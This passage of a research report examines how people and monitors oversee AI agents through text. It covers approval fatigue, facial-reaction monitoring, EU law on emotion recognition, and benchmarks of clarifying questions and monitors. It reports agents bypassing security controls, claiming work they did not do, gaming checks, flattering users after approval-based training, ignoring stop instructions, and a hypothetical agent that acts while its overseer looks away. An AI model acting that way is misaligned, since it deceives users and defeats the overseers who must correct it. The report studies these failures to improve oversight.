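Next, 73 experienced users read short scenarios based on these reports and rated five categories of failure for severity and ease of noticing. The categories they rated as more severe tended to be the ones they expected to be harder to notice (the rank correlation between severity and ease of noticing was −0.61). Bypassing security controls got the highest severity rating, 4.2 out of 5. Users thought it would be hard to notice, along with taking consequential actions without asking and claiming to have done work that the agent hadn't done.

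These are opinions about scenarios, so they don't show how often people would catch such failures in practice. People may also have rated some failures as severe partly because the failures seemed hard to notice. The posts can describe only failures that somebody eventually discovered.

The survey also could count only the failures that users noticed. Five of the 17 people asked said they had experienced an agent bypassing security controls, and four of 17 said they had experienced one that passed a check while missing its purpose. Fifteen of 17 said an agent had agreed with them against the evidence. The first two failures may be rarer, or users may have experienced them without finding out. If people notice only 10% of the most serious misaligned actions, the camera in the example would catch one extra action in every 40.

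### Approval fatigue

People also miss visible faults, especially when approval fatigue makes them click without reading. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so a high rate is not alarming in itself. But the company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command.

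Of the testers, 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had less reason to be careful than Ruth would, because none of their own files were at risk in the test environment. Still, most failed at the first step of the chain even though the dangerous command was on the screen. Some may have read it, felt uneasy and clicked anyway. A camera could have caught that unease, but the experiment doesn't show how many people felt it.

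Other studies suggest that tiredness is only part of the problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on each action separately approved 40% of the overreaching ones. Eighteen prompts are unlikely to exhaust anyone, and some participants may have thought the extra actions were fine, in which case they would have looked content.

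A second group could set rules in advance for spending money, sending messages, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions. About 60% of the unrequested actions then went ahead, nearly all after the person approved them.

Users can't react to a request they never see, and they may not react to one they don't understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, the agent asked, but its prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files.

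A long run of approvals is poor evidence that a user is satisfied. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that it may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep the work moving. Mitchell and colleagues warn that weak oversight could also affect training, since developers use people's responses to improve their models.

A camera could still help by showing when nobody is paying attention. In interviews Dissanayake and colleagues held before their experiment, one person described watching YouTube while a coding agent worked, and another linked careless checking with slouching. If the camera showed Ruth looking at her phone, the agent could treat her "yes" with more caution. But no single sign was reliable. Short prompts could come from someone who was barely thinking or from someone who knew exactly what they wanted.

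Alertness may also fade quickly. In the programming experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the difference could be much smaller than it looks. If the pattern holds, people overseeing agents that rarely fail will seldom be alert.

### Unease without words

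The result changes considerably if overseers often sense that something is wrong without being able to say what. "Something about this bothers me" is an odd thing to type to an agent, so Ruth may wait until she has a proper objection. Suppose she feels uneasy about 60% of the 20 misaligned actions but mentions only a tenth of those. She then catches 1.2 by typing, and the camera catches another 6.8. Even if only half of her unease showed and the detector picked up 40% of that, the camera would add 2.2, still more than she caught by typing.

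People sometimes act on a vague suspicion. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people watched recordings of Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, doing tasks on websites with manipulative designs, such as a preselected box that shared personal data. The agent's written plan appeared beside the video. Participants could skip the task or let the recording continue, which counted as approval. They typically stepped in at the first thing they didn't expect, such as the agent failing to scroll through the terms and conditions, and this helped them avoid traps they hadn't identified.

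People supervising the AI agent Operator did better than people working without an agent on ten of the 16 manipulative designs, equally well on four and worse on two. Some of this advantage came from Operator itself, which the researchers had picked because it was good at avoiding such designs. Watching the agent also narrowed people's attention mostly to whatever it had selected, and they reported noticing fewer manipulative designs than when they did the tasks themselves.

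These participants could express their unease by stopping the agent without giving a reason. A camera would also reveal only unease too weak to make someone press a button. Such unease is probably hard to see on a face, and people are likely to feel it about many harmless actions too. If so, the 5% false-alarm rate is too optimistic.

Reactions may be more useful when someone is supervising live and a few seconds matter. Monitoring people's reactions gained the bench-building robot about two seconds on average. Two seconds would save two messages if an agent were deleting one a second from Ruth's inbox, but none if it had deleted the whole folder with a single command. False alarms also do less harm here if the agent only pauses briefly and then resumes by itself. If it asks a question every time, it adds to the approval fatigue. An early warning is also useful only if the agent obeys it,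 and Yue's email agent did not stop even when told to in plain words.

### When an AI does the checking

Losing nonverbal cues doesn't matter when the monitor is itself an AI, because it doesn't use facial reactions to report what it finds. This arrangement is becoming common. In August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for most Claude Code subscribers. In this mode, an automated classifier reviews the agent's actions, allowing safe ones and blocking risky ones. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic had shown to paid testers. The testers refused only six commands that it would have allowed. Anthropic was testing its own product, but the gap between the classifier and the testers is very large.

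Automated review may do less well when an action is unwanted without being obviously dangerous. Yan's results imply that about 46% of the unrequested actions went ahead under automated review, no better than the 40% that people approved when they decided case by case. A classifier can recognize that deleting a company's database is dangerous, but it can't identify which drafts Ruth planned to reuse unless she has said so. Automated checking avoids the problem of tired overseers, but it may miss a misunderstanding that began with Ruth's typed request because it relies on the same text as the agent to determine what she wants.

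No experiment seems to have directly compared text with face, voice or video as a way for people to catch a misaligned AI. The closest experiments compare different displays of an agent's work. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people answered questions about what an agent had done, and got 93% right with a graphical view and 80% with a standard dashboard. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate. Both studies changed what the overseer could see of the agent, but neither let the agent or anyone else see the overseer.

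Researchers could test this directly by planting misbehaviour in some of an agent's runs and filming every supervisor, but passing the reactions on to the agent in only half of the sessions. During the task, supervisors would also privately note anything that bothered them. Comparing those notes with what they typed to the agent would show how often people notice misbehaviour and say nothing, a figure that was a guess in the example above.

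## What are the risks and limits of letting an AI read its overseers?

The calculation about Ruth's camera assumed that software would correctly read 70% of her visible reactions. The detectors in the robot experiments were much less accurate than that with unfamiliar people. A general AI model that takes in live sound and video might do better, because it can also take into account what the user asked for and what has just happened. But a model that could detect what pleases Ruth might learn to please her instead of doing the job well. European law may also forbid her employer to use it.

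### A nod on a video call

*VideoFDB* (Mazumdar, Park and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI models handle nonverbal cues, using 237 short clips from real two-person video calls. Each clip centres on one of 11 kinds of nonverbal behaviour, such as a nod, a laugh or a glance away while thinking. Just under half of the clips test whether a model can read the behaviour. The model takes the place of one caller, receives the other's sound and picture as if the call were live, and answers aloud. GPT-4o scores the model's replies from 0 to 5, using transcripts, timings and written descriptions of the video. It also scores the real callers.

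One of the measures, conversational flow, is mostly about timing. For example, if the caller pauses mid-thought, the model should wait. People scored 4.20. The best model with video, MiniCPM-o 4.5, scored 3.54, and the Google and OpenAI models scored between 2.20 and 2.81.

Each model was also tested on sound alone. In the table, the first number in each pair is that score, and the second is the score with sound and video.

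| Model | Fluency | Conversational flow | Content that suits the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on the calls | 4.16 | 4.20 | 4.24 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 3.45 → 3.03 | 3.76 → 3.54 | 3.10 → 3.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Native | 3.35 → 3.33 | 2.98 → 2.81 | 3.17 → 3.37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 3.40 → 3.15 | 2.64 → 2.20 | 3.03 → 3.16 |
| OpenAI gpt-realtime | 2.93 → 2.72 | 2.37 → 2.50 | 3.59 → 3.02 |
| OpenAI gpt-realtime-mini | 3.05 → 2.91 | 2.48 → 2.37 | 3.12 → 2.90 |

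No model improved on all three measures when it could see the caller. Two weaker models not shown in the table also became less fluent. Most of the changes are small compared with the uncertainty in the scores, so the safest reading is that video didn't help much, rather than that it did harm.

One reason is that most of the models received only one video frame per second. The behaviour in the clips typically lasted about 2.5 seconds, and many reactions are shorter. A wince that lasts 0.4 seconds has a 40% chance of appearing in a frame. A nod is harder to detect, because a single frame shows the head's position but not its movement. More frames did not solve the problem. MiniCPM-o 4.5, the only model that let the researchers choose the rate, did best at two frames per second. At higher rates its speech became increasingly incoherent, perhaps because the extra frames overloaded it.

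Mazumdar and colleagues also found that some models described the video instead of continuing the conversation. Mini-Omni2 did this in 87% of clips, and gpt-realtime sometimes began with phrases like "I can see you're". Another model, gpt-realtime-mini, apparently ignored the video, since its replies with and without it were paraphrases of each other. Neither behavior would help Ruth. If she frowns at a list of files, she needs the agent to ask which drafts she wants to keep, not to remark that she looks unhappy.

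### Newer systems

Some developers are trying to overcome the limit on frames. Thinking Machines' *Interaction Models* describes a research preview, announced in May 2026, that processes sound and video in slices of a fifth of a second and can speak when something changes in view. According to the company, commercial live systems use only sound to decide when to speak. The company's visual tests involved tasks such as counting push-ups, not reading faces. Pike's *Building for Voice In, Visuals Out* reports an awkward lag in the demonstration videos.

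*UUBench* (Pan, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine "digital humans", AI systems that talk through an animated face. Each system replied to the same 216 clips of people who wanted something, such as sympathy, without saying so outright. An automated judge scored the replies from −3 to 3, where zero means an ordinary reply that fits the cue. Eight of the nine systems scored above zero for how they responded to the purpose of what people said. All nine scored slightly below zero for how they responded to faces, gaze, head movements and gestures, averaging between −0.35 and −0.02. Pan and colleagues call the work a preview and have not yet checked the judge against human ratings.

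Emma had the most human-like visible behaviour of the systems in this test. Nuance Labs' *Meet Emma, the First Nuplex Persona* (2026) presents Emma as an AI that talks with her face as well as her voice, but her scores for responding to the user's face and movements were still negative. An animated face that nods at the right moments looks attentive, so an overseer like Ruth might wrongly assume that the AI has noticed her frown, and not type her objection.

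*FriendBench* (Girard, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared 26 models with people on a task with a definite answer, judging whether two people in a 20-second clip already knew each other. In each clip, the pair discussed a question such as whether they would rather fly or be invisible. Half of the 96 pairs already knew each other.

| Material | Average person | Majority vote of people | Best model |
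|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 50% | 51% | 56% |
| Sound | 56% | 64% | 67% |
| Sound and video | 61% | 72% | 67% |

People did better when they could see the pair as well as hear them, but the best models did not. With only 96 pairs, the difference between the best model and the majority vote could be chance in every row. With video, the best model correctly identified 92% of the strangers but only 42% of the pairs who knew each other, because it usually answered "strangers". A monitor that usually answered "satisfied" could likewise be fairly accurate overall but miss most of an overseer's doubts.

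### When the face contradicts the words

Ruth's "fine, go ahead" is a harder case because her sigh contradicts her words. In *Words Speak Louder?*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) collected 620 clips in which a speaker's words suggest the wrong feeling. In one, somebody says sarcastically that there is no place they would rather be. The models only had to classify the speaker's feeling as positive or negative, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best model without special training was right 33% of the time.

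Three of the models could often answer correctly from the muted video, but their accuracy fell by 46 to 53 percentage points when the researchers added a transcript. The models could read the face, but they followed the words when they had both.

The clips made this failure likely, since Wang and colleagues kept only those whose transcripts had misled most of a panel of text-only models. A program that reversed a text-only model's answers would have got 94% right without seeing or hearing anyone. The models tested were also small, freely downloadable ones, and larger models may weigh the evidence better. But an overseer's reactions are most valuable in these conflicts, because the agent learns little from Ruth's face when it agrees with what she typed.

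Hesitation is also hard for models to recognize. *Knowledge-Guided Multimodal Reasoning over Interacting Streams for Video-Level Ambivalence and Hesitancy Recognition* (2026) cites a baseline score of 0.28 for a model that looked for hesitancy or mixed feelings in video. A coin toss would score about 0.5 if both answers were equally common. This early model had no sound or transcript, so its score is a low starting point.

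### Rewarding a pleased face

Suppose models become good at reading faces, and a company trains its agent on overseers' reactions. The company could set the reward to 1 − *p*, as Kim did with the simulated robot arm, but with *p* as the probability that the overseer looks displeased.

While tidying the folder, the agent notices that the donation figures in Ruth's report don't add up. If it tells her, she will probably frown, so say *p* is 0.7 and the reward is 0.3. If it says nothing and compliments her on the report, *p* is 0.1 and the reward is 0.9. Training on rewards like these would teach the agent to keep quiet. Ruth will look displeased when an auditor finds the mistake, but by then nothing will link her expression to what the agent did.

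Training on deliberate ratings has already had a similar effect. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI partly blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. Because the update combined several changes, it is unclear how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

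*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found that agreeing with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people would prefer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) found that training for human approval made models better at convincing people that their answers were right, but no better at the tasks. After this training, people checking the answers in limited time accepted more wrong ones.

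All of this evidence concerns judgements that people gave on purpose, so applying it to faces is an inference. Faces may be less reliable than ratings. An expression appears within a second or so, before the person has checked anything, so it reflects a first impression even more than a rating does. People also smile for reasons unrelated to the work, as the observers of the simulated taxi did, and an agent could learn to get those smiles by joking. But a face could be more accurate than a rating in some cases, since somebody might wince at gushing praise and still politely click thumbs up.

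### Using reactions only for monitoring

A company could avoid much of this by keeping overseers' reactions out of training. A frown would still pause the agent or flag the session for an investigator, but training would never reward the agent for preventing frowns. Developers must also choose whether to train on readings of a model's internal activity.

The separation is hard to maintain completely. If developers compare five versions of an agent and release the one that draws the fewest frowns, they are selecting for pleased faces even if they never train on them. This puts some pressure on the agent, though much less than millions of training examples would. Frowns also lead to bug reports, which developers may then use to train the agent. That seems acceptable if somebody first checks what was wrong, because the training then rewards fixing the fault rather than avoiding the frown.

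The GPT-4o update shows how selection can go wrong. According to OpenAI, some expert testers said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because its automated tests looked good and users who tried the update seemed to like it. Recordings of the testers' faces might have given their unease more weight, but recordings of the trial users would probably have shown many of them enjoying the model's flattery.

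Another danger is that a misaligned agent could use camera readings of Ruth's attention while it works, acting when she looks away or learning within a session which actions she fails to notice. This risk is hypothetical, but it is a good reason to send the readings to a separate monitor that can pause the agent, rather than to the agent. The agent might still learn something from the timing of the pauses.

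### What a frown means

The argument so far assumes that displeasure has a recognizable look, which Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) questioned in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a review of research on six common emotions. They concluded that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than expected by chance, but that expressions of the same emotion vary a great deal across cultures, situations and people in the same situation. The same expression can also accompany different emotions or none. For example, people scowl when they are concentrating.

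Nuance Labs cites research by Le Mau and colleagues in which even professional actors portraying the same emotion produced widely varying expressions. People in different places can also read the same face differently. In *The fear gasping face as a threat display in a Melanesian society* (Crivelli, Russell and colleagues, 2016), many Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea saw a gasping face as angry or threatening, while Western viewers usually see fear.

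Other researchers have found more consistency in how people use facial expressions. In *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, Cowen, Keltner and colleagues (2021) used software to analyse six million videos from 144 countries. Particular expressions tended to occur in particular settings, such as weddings or sports, and about 70% of these associations held across 12 regions of the world. The two sets of findings are compatible, because a pattern that is clear across millions of videos can still be a poor guide to what Ruth thinks of a list of files.

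But an agent only has to detect whether something is wrong with its work, not what Ruth feels, and developers can test its accuracy against the problems that turn up. Learning one person's habits also helps, as the robot studies found, because the software can compare Ruth's frown with how she looks when she reads. The scientific dispute is therefore less damaging to Ruth's camera than to software that claims to measure how happy a company's staff are.

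Differences between people still matter when many overseers train or correct the same system. Someone with a lively face would send hundreds of corrections a day without trying, while someone with Parkinson's disease, which can reduce facial movement, might send almost none. The AI would adapt more to the first person's preferences than to the second's. *VideoFDB* can't show whether similar problems arise between countries, because all its speakers were in the United States or Canada.

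### The European ban

Article 5(1)(f) of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that infer emotions from biometric data at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has been in place since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of a company's annual worldwide turnover.

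*Red Lines under EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, explains that lawmakers had two main concerns about emotion recognition systems. They doubted that the systems work reliably across people and situations, and they thought workers and students were especially vulnerable to emotional surveillance because they have less power than their employers and schools. The same camera that detects Ruth's doubts about an agent could show her employer that she is bored in meetings. The analysis gives the example of software that infers from employees' faces that they intend to resign.

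The Act defines biometric data as personal data from the technical processing of physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The law firm Freshfields notes that this includes keystroke patterns. The table shows how the Act and the European Commission's guidelines, as FPF and Freshfields describe them, apply to Ruth at work.

| What software concludes about Ruth | What it uses | Does the ban cover it? |
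|---|---|---|
| She is dissatisfied | Her face or voice | Yes |
| She is dissatisfied | The rhythm of her typing | Yes |
| She is dissatisfied | The words she types | No |
| She is tired | Her face | No, because fatigue is not an emotion |
| She has frowned | Her face | No, if the software infers nothing about how she feels |
| She intends to stop the agent | Her face | Unclear: Freshfields says yes, FPF finds the law ambiguous |

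Software may therefore rate the tone of Ruth's messages, as the Google study did with developers' messages, but may not use how hard or fast she types to reach the same conclusion. The ban might also cover an agent that pauses whenever her brow drops, as in the "frowned" row, even if it draws no conclusion about why. If the product exists to detect dissatisfaction, a regulator could reasonably say that the inference is built into it. The guidelines also treat "attitude" as equivalent to emotion, so that companies can't avoid the ban by changing the label.

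Mouse movements and brain signals are harder to classify. Both plausibly count as biometric data, but preferring one answer to another, or noticing an error, is not obviously an emotion. Satisfaction does count as one, because the Act lists it as an example. A system that predicts whether Ruth is satisfied with an answer would therefore be legally riskier for her employer than one that predicts which of two answers she will choose.

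Ruth also can't make the camera legal by agreeing to it, because the ban has no exception for consent. FPF reports that the guidelines interpret "workplace" broadly, and the Dutch data protection authority includes working from home. The ban would not apply if she were sorting her own holiday photographs, but the Act would still treat the emotion recognition as high-risk.

### Is supervising an AI a safety reason?

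The safety exception probably doesn't cover reading overseers' reactions in most office work, even if an employer argues that it makes AI safer. According to FPF, the guidelines limit the exception to protecting life and health and exclude purposes such as protecting property or preventing fraud. Preventing the deletion of drafts, or even of a company database, would not normally qualify.

The argument is stronger for somebody supervising an AI that controls a chemical plant or a robot working near people, because people could die if the AI misses the supervisor's doubt. But the guidelines require an explicit need, and limit any use to what is strictly necessary and proportionate. An employer would have to explain why a stop button, a second supervisor or a slower robot would not be enough. Current detectors miss most errors and raise frequent false alarms, so it is hard to call them necessary.

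The guidelines are not binding, and a court could interpret "safety" more broadly. Elsewhere, the Act defines a "safety component" as something that protects people or property, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. But that definition serves a different purpose, and applying it to the exception would allow much of the surveillance that the ban was meant to prevent.

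FPF notes that even where the exception applies, an employer can't use the data for any other purpose. A plant operator could perhaps have a robot stop when a supervisor looks alarmed, but couldn't then give the recording to a developer to train the next model. The law would in effect require keeping monitoring separate from training, which also guards against approval-seeking.

Some of the more useful things a camera could do, such as checking whether an overseer is exhausted or has turned away from the screen, may not need the exception because they don't require inferring emotion. Data protection law would still apply. In 2022, before the AI Act existed, Hungary's data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken that law by using AI to analyse emotions in voice recordings, and ordered it to stop.

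### Changes to the law in 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left this ban in place. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendments withdrew nothing that already applied and added two prohibitions. These cover sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material, and they took effect on 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

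The amendments delayed the rules for legal but high-risk emotion recognition, such as a system that reads a customer's face, until 2 December 2027, according to Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. But duties to disclose the use of such systems have applied since August 2026, according to the law firm VdA.

Member states may also protect workers more strictly than the Act does. Researchers have more freedom, because the Act exempts AI systems that serve only scientific research, as well as most testing before a product reaches the market. A university could probably film volunteers as they supervise an agent with planted faults, if it followed data protection law. A company could not rely on the testing exemption to try its product on staff in a working office, because that exemption excludes tests in real-world conditions.

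## How can written oversight make up for the missing signals?

If the law bars Ruth's employer from using software that reads her face, and the software would often misread it anyway, the alternative is to change what she and the agent write to each other. Each signal that text removes had a purpose in conversation, and the table pairs it with a written habit or a control that can serve part of that purpose.

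| In the same room | Substitute | Main cost | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzled look | Clarifying question | Interruptions, and time to answer | Confident misreadings |
| Backchannel | Short steps with a check after each | Frequent pauses, then careless approvals | Faults that look right at every step |
| Shared workspace | Live view of the work | Somebody has to watch | Faults too small or too fast to see |
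| Hesitation | Stated assumptions | More to read | Assumptions the agent doesn't list |
| Interruption | Stop button and undo | Slower work, and files kept for longer | Harm that nobody notices in time |

### Asking before acting

AI models have a poor record of asking clarifying questions. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label each turn in chat logs by how it contributed to mutual understanding. Some turns, such as acknowledgements and follow-up questions, advance the conversation. Some try to resolve ambiguity, mostly by asking for or offering clarification. Others address a failure, as when a user corrects the AI, rewords a request or starts again in a new session.

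In logs from two chatbot datasets, the AI clarified in 2% of its turns and users in 6% of theirs. The researchers conclude that models clarify a third as often as people, but the different roles of users and assistants could explain the gap. In a third dataset, people playing the assistant also clarified in only 2% of their turns, though the tasks differed, so this comparison is rough too. The gap in follow-up questions is more convincing, because users asked 15.6 times as many as the chatbots did but only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants did.

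The chatbots also gave more than the user asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for human assistants. A long answer can cover several meanings of a vague question and let the reader choose. An agent tidying a folder can't do this, because it has to either delete the drafts or keep them.

Chatbot failures were more likely right after another failure. In one dataset, users addressed a failure in 12% of opening turns, but in 30% of turns that directly followed another turn addressing a failure. In the other dataset, the figures were 8% and 32%. One misunderstanding may lead to the next, or some requests may be difficult throughout.

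Shaikh and colleagues then built a test, RIFTS, from 1,740 opening messages in real chats. They trained a small model to predict from the first message how the user would continue, and chose the messages with the clearest predictions. An AI passes by asking for clarification where the user was likely to run into trouble, following up where the user was likely to want more, and answering the rest. The models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23%, worse than the 33% expected from guessing. They were right on 96% of the messages that needed only an answer and on about 2% of the others.

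Some of the test's "right" responses are debatable. The "right" reply to "What causes tailbone pain?" is a question, though many people would rather get an answer. A small Llama model scored 54% when a similar predictor determined when it asked, but the researchers had also used such predictors to choose the test messages, which probably raised its score.

Newer agents still seldom ask questions, and the questions they do ask rarely stop them from doing something the user would have forbidden. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents 48 computer tasks, both with complete instructions and with part of the instructions vague or missing. They tested five models in each of four harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. The agents got no replies to their questions, so the researchers used each agent's results with complete instructions to estimate the effect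 of a full answer.

| Missing from the instructions | Finished the task | Obeyed the restrictions | Did both | Did both, if someone had answered its questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | Not applicable |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Background information | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| The restrictions | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

An agent without a goal gets stuck and has a reason to ask, but one that doesn't know the restrictions can still finish the job. Ruth's agent can do this because it has a workable meaning for "old stuff". The 4.7% is a harsh measure, since nobody can knowingly obey an unstated rule and the researchers supplied tools that made violations easy. But it still suggests that waiting for the agent to ask is a poor way to protect the drafts.

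Training can make agents ask for clarification more often. In one test, the agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked about 85.6% of vague instructions. When the test also included clear instructions, the agent judged correctly whether to ask in 84% of cases. But *Asking What Matters* (2026) points out that unnecessary questions waste users' effort, and that users can't answer some of the questions agents ask. Several people who tried a browsing agent for *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* wanted more questions, and two of them wanted the agent to ask all its questions at once.

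### Short steps with a check after each

A listener says "mm-hm" every few seconds, with almost no effort, to let a speaker continue. An agent could invite similar feedback by tidying one subfolder, showing the result and waiting for a reply before it starts on the next.

Checking an agent's work early can catch mistakes that don't show in the final result. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) includes an example described by researchers at a biology laboratory who test agents on ordinary lab tasks. They asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those, but it used one fly's speeds to represent the whole group. By chance, those speeds were close to the group's average, so the final numbers passed the laboratory's test. The team found the shortcut only when it reviewed how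 the agent had done the work. A check after the first step would probably have exposed it, because the agent would have had no separate results for the other flies.

Approving a plan in advance would not have been enough if the plan had described the correct method. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The developers set limits beforehand, worked on plans with the agent, watched it run and reviewed the result.

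Every check interrupts someone, and *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that frequent or rushed approval requests make reviews worse. Checks are therefore best placed before actions that are hard to undo and after steps that many later ones depend on. Current use may not follow this pattern. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that, on Anthropic's public API, people had some form of oversight over 87% of agents' actions in simple tasks but only 67% in complex ones.

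### Watching the work

A live view of the work made pairs of people much faster in the Lego and puzzle experiments, but the person with the view was using it throughout. People who use agents often don't want to watch the whole time. In the first of three studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 12 employees of a large technology company used Magentic-UI, an agent that shows its web browser live beside a written record of its steps. Eight of them wanted to leave it running while they did something else.

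One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 answers were wrong. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three of those users noticed. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, although residents pay different prices. Two users noticed this assumption, one because the agent prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

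A view of the work can also contradict the agent's account. When one participant ordered a pizza with side dishes, the agent had added three items to the basket, according to the record. The participant believed this, but the browser showed two items.

Reading the whole record afterwards is a poor substitute for watching, because the record can be long. Passi and Singh describe five cooperating agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to find which two US presidents were born farthest apart from west to east.

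An overseer may do better by looking at a few things that are easy to judge. The biology team's lead researcher checked one analysis with a plot of the movements of a fly's left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates these legs, so one line should rise as the other falls. If it doesn't, an earlier step has gone wrong. But the plot can miss some errors. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the neighbouring video frame. The program still runs without errors, and the plot still looks plausible.

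### Stating assumptions

If Owen had paused over the drafts, Ruth would have seen that he was making a choice. An agent could state such a choice in writing, as in "I'm counting anything over a year old as old." The second Magentic-UI study tested three ways of summarizing finished work, one of which listed the requirements for a correct answer and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognized 65% of the wrong answers with this list, compared with 39% with a flowchart of the agent's steps. Each design came with different questions, which may explain some of the gap. But people who accepted wrong answers often said the process had looked reasonable, and a flowchart draws attention to the process.

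For the third study, the researchers built an interface that added requirements and assumptions to the ordinary record and linked them to the evidence. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the interface and four without it. The counts in the table are calculated from the averages the researchers reported.

| | Ordinary record | With requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
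| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when participants recognized a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new interface didn't help participants catch any more wrong answers. Their accuracy rose slightly, but only because they rejected fewer right answers. They recognized wrong answers about 40 seconds faster, but the study was too small to rule out chance. More worryingly, when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it. The interface showed a green tick beside each requirement that the agent claimed to have met, even when the claim was false, and the researchers suspect that these ticks partly caused the added confidence.

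Agents may also state assumptions too late. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details from requests to agents that search the web and write long reports. The agents usually didn't notice that anything was missing. When they did, they mostly stated an assumption and carried on instead of asking. In three of four conditions, these reports lost more quality than reports from agents that had noticed nothing. This may be because the agents noticed the gaps that mattered most, but stating an assumption did not make up for the missing details.

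An agent can ask the user about an unclear instruction instead of assuming an answer. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), Sun, Yan and colleagues asked a coding agent to choose the best setting for a classifier without saying whether accuracy or recall (the share of relevant cases the classifier finds) mattered more. One setting gave 70% accuracy and 100% recall, and the other gave 80% accuracy and 33% recall. The agent chose the setting with higher accuracy and explained its assumption in the final message. When the researchers added a review step that looked for unsettled choices before the agent acted, the agent asked the user first. They ran each version only once, so the result illustrates the idea more than it tests it.

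### Choices the agent didn't mention

An agent can list only the assumptions it recognizes, and it may leave some of those out. AgentMonBench, a benchmark from Sun and colleagues, tests whether a second AI, called a monitor, can find important choices that a user should check. It has three parts, with 100 examples in each:

- The researchers deleted requirements from a program's description, and the monitor has to find behaviour that the description no longer covers.
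- They changed five documented behaviours in a program without making its existing tests fail, and the monitor has to find the changes.
- They cut off real coding sessions before the user objected to something, and the monitor has to find the choice that the user was about to object to.

In the real sessions, the eight monitors cited at least one correct piece of evidence in only 34% to 55% of cases. The range rose to 37% to 61% when the researchers organized each record into a graph that groups a user's request with the actions and replies that followed.

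A useful monitor also has to avoid giving warnings when nothing needs checking. The researchers tested three monitors on 50 real sessions that needed a warning and 50 that didn't.

| Monitor | Material | Warned when it should have | Warned when it shouldn't have |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Original record | 90% | 88% |
| | Graph | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | Original record | 50% | 40% |
| | Graph | 58% | 30% |
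| GLM-5.3 | Original record | 46% | 36% |
| | Graph | 54% | 16% |

With the original record, none of the three distinguished the two groups well. Luna warned about nearly everything, which would give Ruth little reason to read its warnings. The graph helped GLM-5.3 most, but it still missed almost half of the sessions that needed attention.

Longer logs probably wouldn't solve this. In every failure the researchers examined from these three monitors on the real sessions, the monitor had received the relevant evidence. Like the aquarium users, the monitors had trouble recognizing which choices mattered.

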